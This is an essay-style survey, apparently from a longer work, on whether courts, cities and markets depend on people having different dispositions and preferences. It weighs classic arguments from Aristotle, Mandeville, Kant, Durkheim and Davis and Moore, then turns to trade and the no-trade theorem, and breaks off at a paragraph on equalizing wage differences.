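# Do social institutions depend on people having different dispositions and preferences?

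## What does it mean for an institution to depend on human differences?

Markets, courts, parliaments and sciences bring together people with different temperaments and wants. Writers in economics, political theory and the philosophy of science have long argued that these institutions work because of that variety, and that some of the useful traits (greed, ambition, stubbornness) are ones most people consider faults. Critics reply that good rules and a sensible division of tasks explain the same successes. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "people differ" and "depend" each have several meanings.

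In a criminal trial, a prosecutor makes the case against the defendant, a defence lawyer challenges it, and a judge enforces the rules and, if there is no jury, decides the verdict. The trial clearly needs people to do different things, but it is less clear whether those people need to have different dispositions. It is natural to suppose that the court works well because it combines a stern prosecutor, a defence lawyer who sympathises with underdogs and a calm judge.

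English practice counts against that picture. Desmond Browne QC, then Chairman of the Bar (the profession of barristers, or courtroom advocates), said in remarks reported by the magazine Counsel that barristers had until then "prosecuted one week, and defended the next". He was worried about the custom because the Crown Prosecution Service, the state's prosecuting body, was doing more of the courtroom work in-house. Even so, of the 1,108 criminal barristers in the Institute for Employment Studies' *Barristers' Working Lives 2025* (2026), 77% were self-employed members of chambers, the shared offices of independent advocates, and 18% were employees. Self-employed barristers are free to work for either side, though the figure doesn't measure how many do both.

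These advocates also do not choose cases according to which causes they like. Their regulator, the Bar Standards Board (2023), summarises the "cab-rank" rule as requiring a self-employed barrister to generally accept a suitable case, whatever they think of the client's character or cause. If prosecuting and defending required different characters, a profession that assigned cases this way should do at least one of the jobs badly. The practice suggests that they do not, but the evidence is not conclusive because the rule is a custom rather than an experiment.

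### Roles and the people who fill them

An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that organises what people do. A role is a position with its own tasks and duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, people in one role in an organised institution can hardly do their work unless people in other roles do theirs. For example, a defence lawyer cannot answer a case that nobody has presented.

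A disposition is a stable tendency to feel or act in a certain way, such as caution, ambition, forgiveness or vindictiveness. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. People can differ in one while sharing the other. A cautious investor and a reckless one may both prefer more money to less, and two equally cautious voters may want opposite parties to win.

An institution can survive when people with different dispositions fill the same role. To use the encyclopedia's example, the US Supreme Court would still have been the Supreme Court if someone other than Brett Kavanaugh had taken his seat. But the character of the people in these roles can still affect the institution. The same entry points out that the British government of the Second World War reflected Winston Churchill's character to some extent. It also notes that an institution has an informal culture, such as a habit of secrecy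 or of loyalty to colleagues, which no written rule mentions. So we can't determine which dispositions matter from a list of roles alone.

Differences that a role produces are also easy to mistake for differences that people brought to it. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) reports a classroom exercise run over six semesters at two American law schools. Students in groups of three were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or sit as a justice in an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Most had half an hour or less to read the materials, and then ten minutes to argue. Afterwards, all 391 students predicted how the real court would rule. Among those who had argued for the government, 50% predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the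 justices. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

Because the roles were assigned at random, prior character cannot explain the gap. Spamann cautions that a 30-point difference is compatible with 70% of the students having no bias at all. The participants were also students predicting a ruling, so the result may not hold for professionals deciding how to run a case.

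But something similar happens to professionals. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led some to believe falsely that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big by the standards of psychology.

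Comparisons of people already in their jobs are harder to interpret. Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023), in *Biases in legal decision-making*, compared prosecutors, defence lawyers, law students and laypeople, and found prosecutors markedly more inclined to judge conduct negligent and to reach factual conclusions that favour conviction. This may be because severe people become prosecutors or because the job makes people severe. Only the first explanation would suggest that the role draws on a distinct kind of person, and even that would not show that the court needs such a person in the role. In the same study, being a prosecutor or a defence lawyer did not affect how prone people were to standard errors of reasoning.

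### Dispositions, objectives and behaviour

Three questions about any group need separate answers. Are its members' dispositions alike? Do they share an objective? Do they behave alike?

Two lawyers with identical temperaments will pursue opposite verdicts if one acts for the state and the other for the defendant. The first calls an eyewitness, and the second tries to discredit her testimony. If they swapped clients, they would swap behaviour too.

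These lawyers have like motives because each wants the same kind of thing for themselves, namely to win. People with like motives can conflict precisely because their motives are alike, as when two passengers each want the last free seat on a train. Agents have a uniform objective, by contrast, when they all rank the outcomes for the whole group in the same way, as two parents do when both want their child to have the seat.

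The trial has four possible outcomes: the court may convict a guilty defendant, acquit an innocent one, acquit a guilty one or convict an innocent one. If the prosecutor, the defender and the judge all rank the two correct verdicts above the two errors, they have a uniform objective (leaving aside how they compare the errors). A prosecutor who simply wants their side to win ranks both convictions above both acquittals, and a defender with the same motive ranks both acquittals above both convictions.

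Sources on real courts in the United States differ about which description fits. An older American code of legal ethics, which appears in the University of Houston Law Center's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, gives the public prosecutor the duty "to seek justice, not merely to convict". Under that code, the prosecutor and the judge share an objective. But according to *Against Adversary Prosecution* (2018), prosecutors and the public see a contest that the government loses when the defendant goes free, and everyone expects the prosecutor to plan to win.

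Ortman (2023) attributes part of the trouble to what the two sides have in common. American prosecutors belong to the same profession as defence lawyers, with the same education and regulation, and he argues that the profession's norms allow and even encourage prosecutors to put tactics before justice. If he is right, belonging to the same profession has helped to keep the two sides' objectives apart, so making people more alike does not reliably make them want the same result.

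People with the same objective may still act differently. A defence lawyer who cares only about correct verdicts may still argue hard for acquittal if she thinks the court decides better after hearing the best case for each side. The Bar of Northern Ireland's *Access to Justice* states that passing judgment is the role of judges and juries, not advocates. Different behaviour therefore does not show that people have different characters or want different things. Conversely, a merciful judge and a vengeful one will pass the same sentence where a statute fixes it.

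### Level and spread

"Society needs greed" and "society needs some greedy and some generous people" require different evidence, because the first claim is about the average level of a trait and the second is about its spread, or dispositional diversity.

Suppose we could score greed from 1 to 10 and compare three towns. In Aston everyone scores 5. In Barton half the people score 1 and half score 9, so the average is also 5, but the standard deviation is 4 instead of zero. In Carlton everyone scores 9. If Carlton prospers and Aston does not, that is evidence that greed helps, but not that variety does, because everyone within each town is equally greedy. To learn whether variety helps, we have to compare Aston with Barton, which have the same average. An argument that contrasts a selfish society with a saintly one compares average levels of selfishness, so if it succeeds, it supports making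 everyone more selfish.

Complaints about judges contain the same ambiguity. Berryessa et al. (2023), in *Prosecuting from the bench*, cite a count of four times as many former prosecutors as former defence lawyers on the US federal bench. One worry is that the average judge leans towards the prosecution, which a bench of uniformly even-handed judges would fix. Another is that former defence lawyers notice things that former prosecutors miss, in which case the bench needs a mix of both. This example concerns careers rather than dispositions, but the same distinction applies to dispositions.

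*What's the Difference?* (Harrison and Klein, 2007), a management paper, sorts differences within a group into separation, variety and disparity. Separation is distance along a single scale, such as leniency. Variety is difference in kind, such as what each member knows. Disparity is inequality in something people value, such as pay or power. A panel of judges split between harsh and lenient has a lot of separation but very little variety. So evidence that a group benefits when its members know different things is weak evidence that it benefits when they have different dispositions.

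### How strong is the dependence?

The strongest claim is that an institution could not exist if people did not differ in their dispositions and preferences. This is true of few institutions, but a celibate religious order is one. Its members have no children, so it lasts only while enough other people prefer family life and have children, some of whom later join.

More often, the claim is that the institution works better with the variety than without it. A panel of judges might catch more mistakes if one member is suspicious of eyewitnesses and another is suspicious of experts. Without that mixture, the panel would still be a court, but a worse one. Anyone making such a claim needs to say how they measure "better" and roughly how large the gain is.

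This claim is often confused with a weaker one, that a trait helps only because of some other fault that nobody can remove, such as selfishness or missing information. The weaker claim is a second-best argument. If prosecutors put winning before justice, a court may badly need defenders who distrust everything the prosecution hands over. But if prosecutors disclosed everything and pressed only sound cases, the same distrust would mostly waste time. A second-best argument can be a good guide to action where the fault is permanent, but it gives no reason to preserve the fault and no longer applies once someone finds a way to fix it.

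### The replacement test

A thought experiment helps to separate these claims for any institution. We imagine replacing every member with a copy of one well-chosen member, while keeping the roles and rules the same. Each copy knows only what the previous holder of its post knew. We then ask what would stop working.

A group gains nothing from differences among its members if all posts call for the same abilities and each member adds to the result separately. If member *i* has traits *x_i* and contributes *g(x_i)*, a group of *n* members produces *g(x_1) + … + g(x_n)*. Copies of the best contributor would produce *n* times the largest of those terms, which is at least as much, because any difference in contributions means that some members contribute less than the best.

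Variety passes the test only if one of those assumptions is false. Perhaps different posts require different traits and no single person has them all. Or the value of one member may depend on what the others are like. A second careful reader of a case file adds little if the first has already found whatever careful readers find, while a reader who thinks differently might add a lot. Anyone who claims that an institution needs varied people should be able to point to one of these conditions.

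The result of the test depends partly on who may be copied. If the choice is limited to people as they are, the copies may all be somewhat selfish, and arrangements that offset selfishness still serve a purpose. If the test allows copying a saint, needs that existed only because of selfishness disappear, which shows that arguments based on those needs are second-best. Real institutions also often do not know whom to copy. Keeping a mixture of people is then sensible insurance, but it would lose that value if the institutions learned who was best.

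We can apply the test to the trial by copying one able and even-tempered barrister into all three seats. The prosecutor builds a case from the police file, the defender looks for holes in it, and the judge rules on what each may say. Given Spamann's results, the three may soon disagree about the merits as well. If the original barrister wants to win, the two advocates also have opposing objectives, but if the barrister cares only about the right verdict, all three share an objective despite their different jobs.

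Filling the court with copies of one barrister could still make it worse at its work. If the barrister trusts eyewitnesses too readily, the defending copy will not challenge an unreliable one, and the judging copy will not notice the omission. And if no one person has both the combativeness an advocate needs and the patience a judge needs, at least one role will be filled poorly. Nobody has tried this, so the size of either loss is a guess. The result would still be a court, because copying the person preserves the separation of roles that a court cannot do without.

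## How good are the classic arguments that society needs varied or bad motives?

### Unity in the city

Plato's *Republic* describes an ideal city whose guardians, the ruling and fighting class, share wives, children and property, so that all of them call the same things "mine". Its main speaker, Socrates, assumes that a city is better the more unified it is. Aristotle, in *Politics* (about 350 BCE), replied that a city could become so unified that it stopped being a city. His argument has four steps:

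1. As a city became more unified, it would come to resemble a household, and eventually a single person.
2. Neither a household nor a person is a city, because a city consists of many people of different kinds.
3. People form cities in order to be self-sufficient. A household is more self-sufficient than a person, and a city more so than a household.
4. So complete unity would destroy a city, and less unity is better than more.

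Aristotle contrasted the city with a military alliance, in which extra allies help even if they are all alike, just as extra weight tips a scale. An alliance resembles the additive group in the replacement test, where copies of the best member do at least as well as a mixture. But Aristotle thought that similar people could not form a city at all. This is a very strong claim about spread, because it makes variety a condition of the city's existence.

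He mostly meant differences of role, such as those between shoemakers and carpenters or between rulers and ruled. He preferred to keep the same people in power where some are naturally better suited to it, but wanted citizens who are natural equals to take turns in office, "as if they were no longer the same persons". A city that rotates its rulers in this way does not depend on their having a special character.

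A defender of Plato can also accept step 2, because the city in the *Republic* already has different kinds of people. Aristotle quotes the passage in which the god mixes gold into some souls, silver into others, and brass and iron into those of craftsmen and farmers. The guardians share attachments and aims, and people in different jobs can share those. So the argument does not rule out a city with a uniform objective. Aristotle seems to have partly agreed, since he wanted unity "in some respects only" and expected education to produce it.

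Aristotle's practical objection to Plato is better. He argued that people take least care of what belongs to everyone, because each thinks mainly of his own affairs and expects someone else to do the shared duty. A household with many servants may get worse service than one with a few. In Plato's city, he said, every citizen would have a thousand sons, and all of them would be neglected.

This second argument doesn't require variety, because it works even if everybody is equally inclined to put their own affairs first. It concerns the level of self-regard. It is also a second-best argument, because citizens who cared about every child as their own would not neglect any of them. But Aristotle would not have called the underlying trait a fault, since he considered self-love natural and blamed only its excess. He recommended private property that owners willingly let their friends use, and he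 gave lawmakers the job of making citizens that generous.

### Vice and prosperity

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician working in London, went much further than Aristotle and attributed prosperity to vice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he published his poem about a beehive in 1705 to show what would happen if moral reformers succeeded in a rich country like England.

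Mandeville's *The Grumbling Hive* describes bees who cheat in every trade. Lawyers stir up disputes, physicians care more about fame and fees than about patients, and ministers rob the crown. Yet the hive is rich, populous and feared. The bees keep complaining about fraud until the god Jove loses patience and makes them all honest.

Debtors now pay what they owe, so lawyers have no work. The smiths who made locks and prison bars leave along with the jailers. One official replaces three who used to watch and help each other steal. The bees also stop buying on credit and following fashion, which ruins builders, weavers and painters. The few who remain defeat their invaders but lose many thousands, and the survivors fly off to live virtuously in a hollow tree.

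The argument behind the story is roughly this:

1. A rich, populous and powerful nation has to keep a great many people in work.
2. Vice creates most of that work. Pride and love of luxury create demand for goods, while theft and fraud create jobs for people who guard against them.
3. Honest and frugal people do not have these vices.
4. So a nation cannot be both honest and great.

Mandeville compares a hive of cheats with a hive of honest bees, so he is comparing levels, as in the comparison between Carlton and Aston. A few lines do suggest a benefit from spread. Opposed parties help each other as if from spite, and the miser's avarice serves the spendthrift. In his later commentary he likens misers and spendthrifts to two poisons that combine to make a medicine. But he never compares that mixture with a population of moderate savers, who might produce the same total of saving and spending.

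He limited his conclusion in two ways that his critics often ignored. One is that only greatness requires vice. In the reformed hive peace and plenty continue, though life is plain, and in the Online Library of Liberty's edition of *The Fable of the Bees*, the book that grew out of the poem, he allows that virtues "may render a small Nation Good". (He gets carried away at the end of that volume and claims that without evil, society would be spoiled "if not totally dissolved". His own honest bees still have priests, ministers and an army.)

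The other limit is that vice helps only under restraint. The poem compares vice to a vine, which bears fruit once someone has pruned and tied it. The *Fable* credits "the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician" with turning private vices into public benefits.

The usual reply, from Adam Smith, is that Mandeville used the word "vice" too broadly. In *The theory of moral sentiments* (1759), Smith accused Mandeville of treating every passion as wholly vicious, whatever its strength or object. By Mandeville's standard, even wearing a clean shirt is a luxury. Smith granted that if a taste for fine buildings, furniture, painting and music counts as luxury and ostentation, then luxury and ostentation are public benefits, because the arts would languish without customers. But he saw no reason to call such tastes vices in people who can afford them.

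Mandeville's strict usage rested on a theory that an act is virtuous only if it involves self-denial and that all natural passions are selfish, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* explains. On his account, even someone who snatches a baby from a fire is sparing themselves the pain of watching it burn. According to the Stanford entry, his contemporary Joseph Butler objected that nobody uses the word "selfish" this way. Pity differs from greed because it is satisfied only when the other person is better off.

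The theory also makes Mandeville's slogan trivial. Luban (2015), in *Bernard Mandeville as moralist and materialist*, points out that if all action comes from self-love, and self-love is a vice, then every public benefit comes from private vice by definition. We would still not know which vices produce which benefits. Luban adds that many of Mandeville's prominent critics agreed that commerce was beneficial and objected only to his calling it vicious.

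David Hume, a philosopher and friend of Smith's, gave Mandeville a shorter answer. According to Furuya (2002), in *The 'private vices, public benefits' controversy*, Hume held that whatever is useful to the public cannot properly be called a vice, so Mandeville's paradox is a mistake about words. This seems too quick to me, because we would have to stop calling a fraud a vice if it happened to create jobs.

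Smith's reply works for vanity and comfort, but the poem also includes theft, bribery and fraud, which are vices on anyone's definition. For these, the weak point in Mandeville's argument is the economics. In the *Fable*, he imagines that every ship has fair winds and a sober crew, and guesses that the country would then need only a quarter of its merchant ships and a sixth of its sailors. He concludes that a hundred bales of cloth lost in the Mediterranean do the English poor as much good as if they had reached Smyrna, because the workers who made and carried the cloth have already received most of their wages.

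But the merchant who loses the cloth then has less money to spend on other things, quite possibly including more cloth. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made this point in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850) with a shopkeeper who has to replace a broken window and therefore can't buy shoes. The glazier gains what the shoemaker loses, so the broken window is a net loss. Smiths who no longer make locks can likewise make ploughs. Mandeville avoids this conclusion by having his unemployed bees find every other trade full.

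That can happen for a time in a slump, and John Maynard Keynes quoted the poem with some sympathy in *The General Theory* (1936). But a slump lacks spending, which a government can supply without any help from burglars by paying people to build houses.

Mandeville's faith in skilful politicians causes a further problem. If everyone is selfish, it is unclear why politicians would manage selfishness for the public good. James Madison's proposal to set officials' ambitions against each other is one answer. According to *Smith Snark on Bernard Mandeville* (Hurtado 2022), Mandeville assumed that legislators aim at national prosperity, whereas Smith thought that merchants had passed off their own interest as everyone's. The two also disagreed about what prosperity is. Mandeville thought a nation's surest wealth was a large number of hard-working poor people, and he wanted them to stay poor so that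 they would keep working. Smith regarded rising wages as a sign of success.

A more modest idea survives. Liberty Matters (2020), an online symposium on Mandeville, cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's praise for Mandeville's insight that people's actions in a complex society have results very different from what they intended. Hayek added that this is true whether their aims are selfish or altruistic, so the insight, though important, gives vice no special role. A baker helps to set the price of flour without meaning to, whether the baker wants to feed the hungry or get rich.

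### Rivalry and talent

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), also thanked nature for some unattractive traits, but because they develop human talents rather than because they create jobs. He assumed that a creature's natural capacities are meant to develop fully. In humans, reason develops only over many generations and with great effort, and people are inclined to be lazy. They want company, but each also wants everything to go his own way and expects the others to resist. Kant called this combination "unsocial sociability". It leads people to compete for honour, power and possessions, and so to work. Without it, he thought, they would have lived like contented shepherds, as good-natured as their sheep, and their talents would have stayed hidden.

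Like Mandeville, Kant thought the trait was useful only when restrained. He thought the passions that make life without law unbearable "do the most good" once a civil order contains them. He compared people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each must reach past the others for air and light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked.

The forest example shows why this argument concerns the level of a motive. The trees compete because they all need the same light, which corresponds to people having like motives, as the previous section defined them. A forest of identical trees would grow just as straight. Kant likewise says that each man finds the unsocial tendency in himself, and the argument doesn't require some people to have more of it than others.

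One could attack Kant's assumption that nature has purposes. McCloughan (2003) defends Kant in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, but lists the charge that purposes in history are incoherent among the main objections to the theory. A respectable defence draws on Allen Wood (2009), who describes the essay in *Kant's Fourth Proposition* as presenting an "idea" in Kant's technical sense, a concept that guides inquiry. On that reading, Kant is suggesting how to look for order in history and need not claim to have observed nature's intentions. But a guide to inquiry is not evidence that talent would have stayed dormant without rivalry, and we would need such evidence because curiosity, play and affection for one's children are obvious alternative explanations of why people exert themselves.

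A better reply comes from Kant's own discussion of war. He argued that wars and the cost of preparing for them would eventually drive states into a league with common laws. But he added that states could have used reason to see the need for this at the start, "with far less sad experience". If reason can replace war between states, we should at least ask whether it (or something else) can replace vanity and greed between people. Kant did worry that people might become inactive in a peaceful world, so he wouldn't have wanted to remove all opposition. But he also complained that armaments hold back the development that antagonism is supposed to bring about.

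### Crime among saints

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) that crime is a normal part of a healthy society. He defined a crime as an act that offends strong, widely shared feelings. To abolish theft, a society would have to make everyone feel more strongly about other people's property. But people who felt that strongly would also be outraged by sharp dealing that they now merely disapprove of, and would start to punish it. Durkheim imagined a monastery of perfect saints. It would have no crimes in our sense, but small faults would cause as much scandal there as serious offences do elsewhere.

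He also thought crime was useful. Moral beliefs have to change with conditions, so their hold on people must not be too strong, and a society that could suppress every criminal could also suppress every reformer. His example was Socrates, whom Athens convicted under its laws and whose independence of mind helped prepare a morality that the Athenians needed.

Durkheim's argument does depend on differences between people. They differ in heredity, upbringing and surroundings, so some will always conform less than others. Raising average conformity doesn't eliminate deviance, because the standard rises with it.

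Durkheim's example of the saints makes it plausible that people will always condemn something, but a monastery where rudeness is the worst offence still has no murder. A state can also punish violence while tolerating heretics like Socrates. Durkheim's argument assumes that a society can't weaken conformity of opinion without also weakening obedience to laws against violence, but countries such as Norway, with few murders and a great deal of free speech, suggest that it can. He did not conclude that we should welcome crime. He compared it to pain, which is a normal part of how the body works even though everyone rightly dislikes it.

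### Unequal rewards

Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore, two American sociologists, offered the best-known modern argument of this family in *Some Principles of Stratification* (1945). They wanted to explain why every society gives some positions more pay and prestige than others:

1. Some positions matter more to a society than others, and some require scarce talent or long training.
2. A society has to get qualified people into these positions and motivate them to do the work.
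3. Qualified people will not make the necessary sacrifices without extra rewards. Few would endure medical school, for example, if doctors earned no more than anyone else.
4. So every society must reward positions unequally.

In Davis and Moore's argument, posts, talents and rewards vary, but motives are alike, because the argument assumes that people generally respond to money, comfort and prestige. More varied preferences would weaken their case. If enough able people loved medicine for its own sake, hospitals could fill their posts without paying much extra.

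Melvin Tumin replied in 1953 in a paper with almost the same title. He asked how anyone could tell which positions matter most. A factory needs its unskilled workers as well as its engineers, and if we measure importance by pay, we can't then use importance to explain pay. He also doubted that talent is as scarce as it looks, because in unequal societies no one finds out what poor children could have done. (Smith had similarly suspected that the philosopher and the street porter differed less in natural talent than they seemed to.) Tumin thought the sacrifices of training were exaggerated too, since parents often pay for it, students live pleasantly while they study, and graduates usually make up the lost earnings within about ten years.

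His most important point was that societies could rely less on pay and prestige and more on interest in the work or a sense of duty, which nobody had shown would fail. Davis and Moore can fairly answer that nobody had shown these motives would succeed on a large scale either. But they concluded that inequality is necessary everywhere, so they need to rule the alternatives out. Their argument also doesn't establish how much inequality is necessary. Even if a doctor had to earn 50% more than a nurse for anyone to train as a doctor, that wouldn't justify earning five times as much.

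### From useful to necessary

Tumin's complaint applies to a whole way of arguing. In a functional argument, someone explains or defends a trait by its useful effect on a larger system. The philosopher Carl Hempel set out the logic in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). Simplified a little, his schema is:

- System *s* is working adequately.
- *s* works adequately only if it meets need *n*.
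- If *s* had trait *i*, then *s* would meet need *n*.
- Therefore *s* has trait *i*.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A warm house must have some source of heat, and a coal fire would provide it, but the house may have radiators instead. To reach the conclusion, we would have to add that *only* trait *i* could meet the need. Without that premise, we can infer only that the system has something that meets the need. Mandeville's argument has the same gap, since a nation may need work for its people without needing fraud to supply it.

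In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), Robert Merton called the possibilities missing from these arguments "functional alternatives", meaning other ways to meet the same social need. His main example was the political machine, the network of party bosses who ran many American cities. The bosses were corrupt, but they also found jobs for immigrants and helped poor families without asking humiliating questions. Merton advised reformers to work out who else would do this before removing the bosses.

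Anyone who defends an unpleasant trait as socially necessary has to consider alternatives to it, but a critic has to name one that would work in the society as it is. Merton stressed that a society's other arrangements limit which substitutes are possible. Public spirit, for example, is a poor alternative if nobody knows how to instill it.

### From useful to explained

Claiming that greed is useful is different from claiming that it exists *because* it is useful, and Durkheim had warned against confusing the two. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and later work, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster held the second claim to a much higher standard. He argued that an effect explains a pattern of behaviour only if it meets five conditions. The behaviour must produce the effect, and the effect must benefit some group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it, and the group must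 not recognise that the behaviour causes it. Finally, the effect must sustain the behaviour through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

Competition between firms can meet these conditions. Suppose a bakery always orders its flour on Mondays, which saves money, though nobody there has noticed. The bakery grows, rivals without the habit close, and the habit becomes more common. The saving explains why the habit spread, because it helped the bakery outcompete its rivals.

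Such a feedback loop is hard to find in most of the classic arguments. Durkheim believed that punishing criminals brings a community together, but even if it does, there is no obvious way for that togetherness to cause more crime. Davis and Moore, who called inequality an "unconsciously evolved" device, do have a candidate, because employers who can't fill a post tend to raise the pay. But that loop responds to how hard a post is to fill, not how important it is, so it would raise a scarce celebrity chef's pay as readily as a scarce surgeon's.

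G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, thought Elster was asking for too much. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) and in later replies to Elster, he argued that we can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects before we know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin had reason to think that animals have many of their features because they are useful, although they couldn't explain how usefulness produced them. Cohen required a general pattern. If societies go on to acquire a trait whenever it would help them, and not otherwise, then the trait's usefulness is probably part of the explanation.

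Elster answered that such a pattern might have another cause. Perhaps rich societies tend both to benefit from ambition and to produce it, with neither fact explaining the other. Cohen seems right that a mechanism isn't strictly necessary, but his alternative requires many comparable cases. Neither Mandeville nor Kant had these, since Mandeville described one imaginary beehive and Kant had only one human history to draw on.

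Philip Pettit proposed a more modest role for functional explanation in *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996). A custom's benefit can explain why the custom is resilient, even if it doesn't explain how the custom arose. Suppose villagers meet in the pub every Friday because they like drinking together. They also learn there who is selling a cow or needs help with the harvest. This benefit may play no part in why anyone goes this week, but if attendance fell, people would begin to miss useful news, and some would come back.

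We can test Pettit's version by seeing what happens to a trait under pressure. Davis and Moore's argument gains some support if a government cuts doctors' pay and hospitals soon top it up because they can't recruit, but not if the posts stay full.

### From useful to justified

Even if a trait serves a social function, it doesn't follow that we should keep it. The American sociologist Herbert Gans illustrated this in *The Positive Functions of Poverty* (1972) by listing fifteen functions of poverty. Poor people do dirty and dangerous work for low wages, which subsidises everyone who buys the results. They provide jobs for police officers, social workers and pawnbrokers. They buy stale bread and second-hand clothes that no one else wants, and they give better-off people someone to look down on.

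Gans was not defending poverty, and he found many alternatives to it. Employers could pay more for dirty work, for example, and social workers could help other clients. But these alternatives would leave affluent people worse off, and he suggested that this is one reason why poverty persists.

So "useful to society" often means "useful to some people at the expense of others". Mandeville's case for keeping labourers poor looks weaker once we ask whether the labourers benefit. Even a trait that helps everyone on balance may be wrong to encourage, because it harms the people who have it or their victims. For this reason, philosophers who write about mandevillian virtues, which are personal vices that benefit a group, still call them vices.

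### A checklist for later arguments

The arguments about markets, governments, science and cooperation in the following sections are better than these in some respects, mainly because their authors often provide models or data. The same questions apply to them:

- Does the argument call for different dispositions, or would different roles or knowledge be enough?
- Does it concern the level of a trait or its spread? If spread, has anyone compared a mixed group with a uniform group that has the same average?
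- What else could produce the benefit, and would that alternative work in practice?
- Would the trait still help if some other fault, such as selfishness or bad rules, disappeared?
- If the trait is supposed to exist because it is useful, what keeps it in place?
- Who gets the benefit, and who pays for it?

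## Do markets and jobs need people who want different things?

People who want the same things may still have reason to trade, partly because they may own different goods and do different work. So although markets look like the clearest case of an institution that depends on human differences, those differences may not have to be in what people want.

### Swapping what people already own

Suppose Ana and Ben each own four apples and four pears. Ana values each apple at 3 and each pear at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. Each starts with fruit worth 16 to them. If Ana swaps all her pears for Ben's apples, each ends up with fruit worth 24.

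Now suppose both people value every piece of fruit at 2. Each again starts with fruit worth 16 to them, but no swap helps. The average taste is the same in both pairs, so the first pair's gain of 8 each comes from the difference between their tastes. Most of the classic arguments don't include a comparison like this, in which the average stays the same and only the spread changes.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a beggar who exchanges the old clothes he is given for others that suit him better (*Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, AdamSmithWorks). The exchange leaves him better off even though nobody has made anything new.

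The result for Ana and Ben depends on the stock of fruit being fixed. Two copies of Ana who could choose what to plant would grow only apples, and each would have fruit worth 24. Different tastes help when the goods already exist in a mixture that no single person would have chosen.

People with identical tastes also trade if they start with different goods. A fisherman with a barrel of herring and a farmer with a sack of flour will do business because neither wants to live on one food. (Even identical owners of identical goods may swap. Two sisters who each own half the pieces of two jigsaws can make one complete puzzle each.)

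### Trading on news

Many people who buy shares believe they know something the seller doesn't. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved that, under certain conditions, private information won't lead anyone to trade. Before the information arrives, trading has already divided goods and risks so well that no further deal could help one person without hurting another. The traders dislike risk and agree on how to interpret news, as they would if they had started with the same beliefs. Any trade must also be acceptable to everyone, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

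The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after the news, everyone openly agreed that some trade was good for them. Before the news, they could have signed a contract to make that trade if this situation arose, and all of them would have expected to gain. But earlier trading had left no such contract to sign.

A numerical example from the same paper shows how the reasoning works between two people. Suppose Carla wins a dollar from Dev if the harvest is good and pays him a dollar if it is bad. There are five possible crop reports, and Carla and Dev each have a source who narrows down the possibilities.

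| Report | Chance of this report | Chance of a good harvest | What Carla learns | What Dev learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true report is 3. Carla learns that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest two-thirds likely. Dev learns that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest two-thirds likely. If they reason no further, both are willing to bet.

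But Carla can learn something from Dev's willingness to bet. If the report were 5, she would know it and refuse. So if Dev had learned "4 or 5" and saw her accept, he would infer that the report was 4, which favours her, and would back out. Since he is still willing, Carla can infer that the report is 3, where the odds are even. Dev can reason about Carla in the same way. If they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

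The theorem counts against the idea that differing tastes keep people trading in financial markets. The traders can differ in taste, in wealth, and even in how likely they initially thought a good harvest was. Those differences explain why they trade at first, but once they have traded, news alone gives them no reason to trade again.

Real markets have enormous trading volumes, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Some people sell because they need cash or want to insure against a new risk. Others are "noise traders", which usually means people who trade on rumours or hunches as if these were information, and sometimes means anyone who trades for reasons unrelated to what an asset is worth. Fischer Black argued in *Noise* (1986) that they make liquid markets possible, because an informed trader needs somebody to trade with. They also help to solve a puzzle that Sanford Grossman and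 Joseph Stiglitz raised in 1980. If prices already revealed all information, nobody would pay for research, so the information would never get into prices.

A market may need some people to trade for reasons other than information, but they need not differ in disposition from everyone else. One saver might sell shares to buy a house in the same week that another, with the same temperament, buys shares for a new pension. A high level of overconfidence could also lead people to trade, even if everyone were equally overconfident. If all traders think their own research is better than everyone else's, they will read the same news differently and bet against each other.

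Noise traders also lose money to informed traders by providing this service, and there are other ways to provide it. The sponsor of a prediction market, where people bet on future events, can fund an automated trader that is expected to lose money, so that informed people can profit without anyone else making foolish trades.

The theorem arguably leaves out how markets work. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, prices can change to reflect private information without anyone trading. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) argues that this assumes every trader can calculate the right price, which removes the need to explain how prices form. The objection seems fair. The theorem still rules out one explanation of trade, but it doesn't show which of the others is correct.

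### Unpleasant work

In a memoir of the economist Sherwin Rosen, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) calls diversity "key" in labour markets, because workers differ in their skills and in their preferences about things like danger, location and flexible hours. Rosen's *The Theory of Equalizing Differences* (1986) explains how wages match these workers to jobs.

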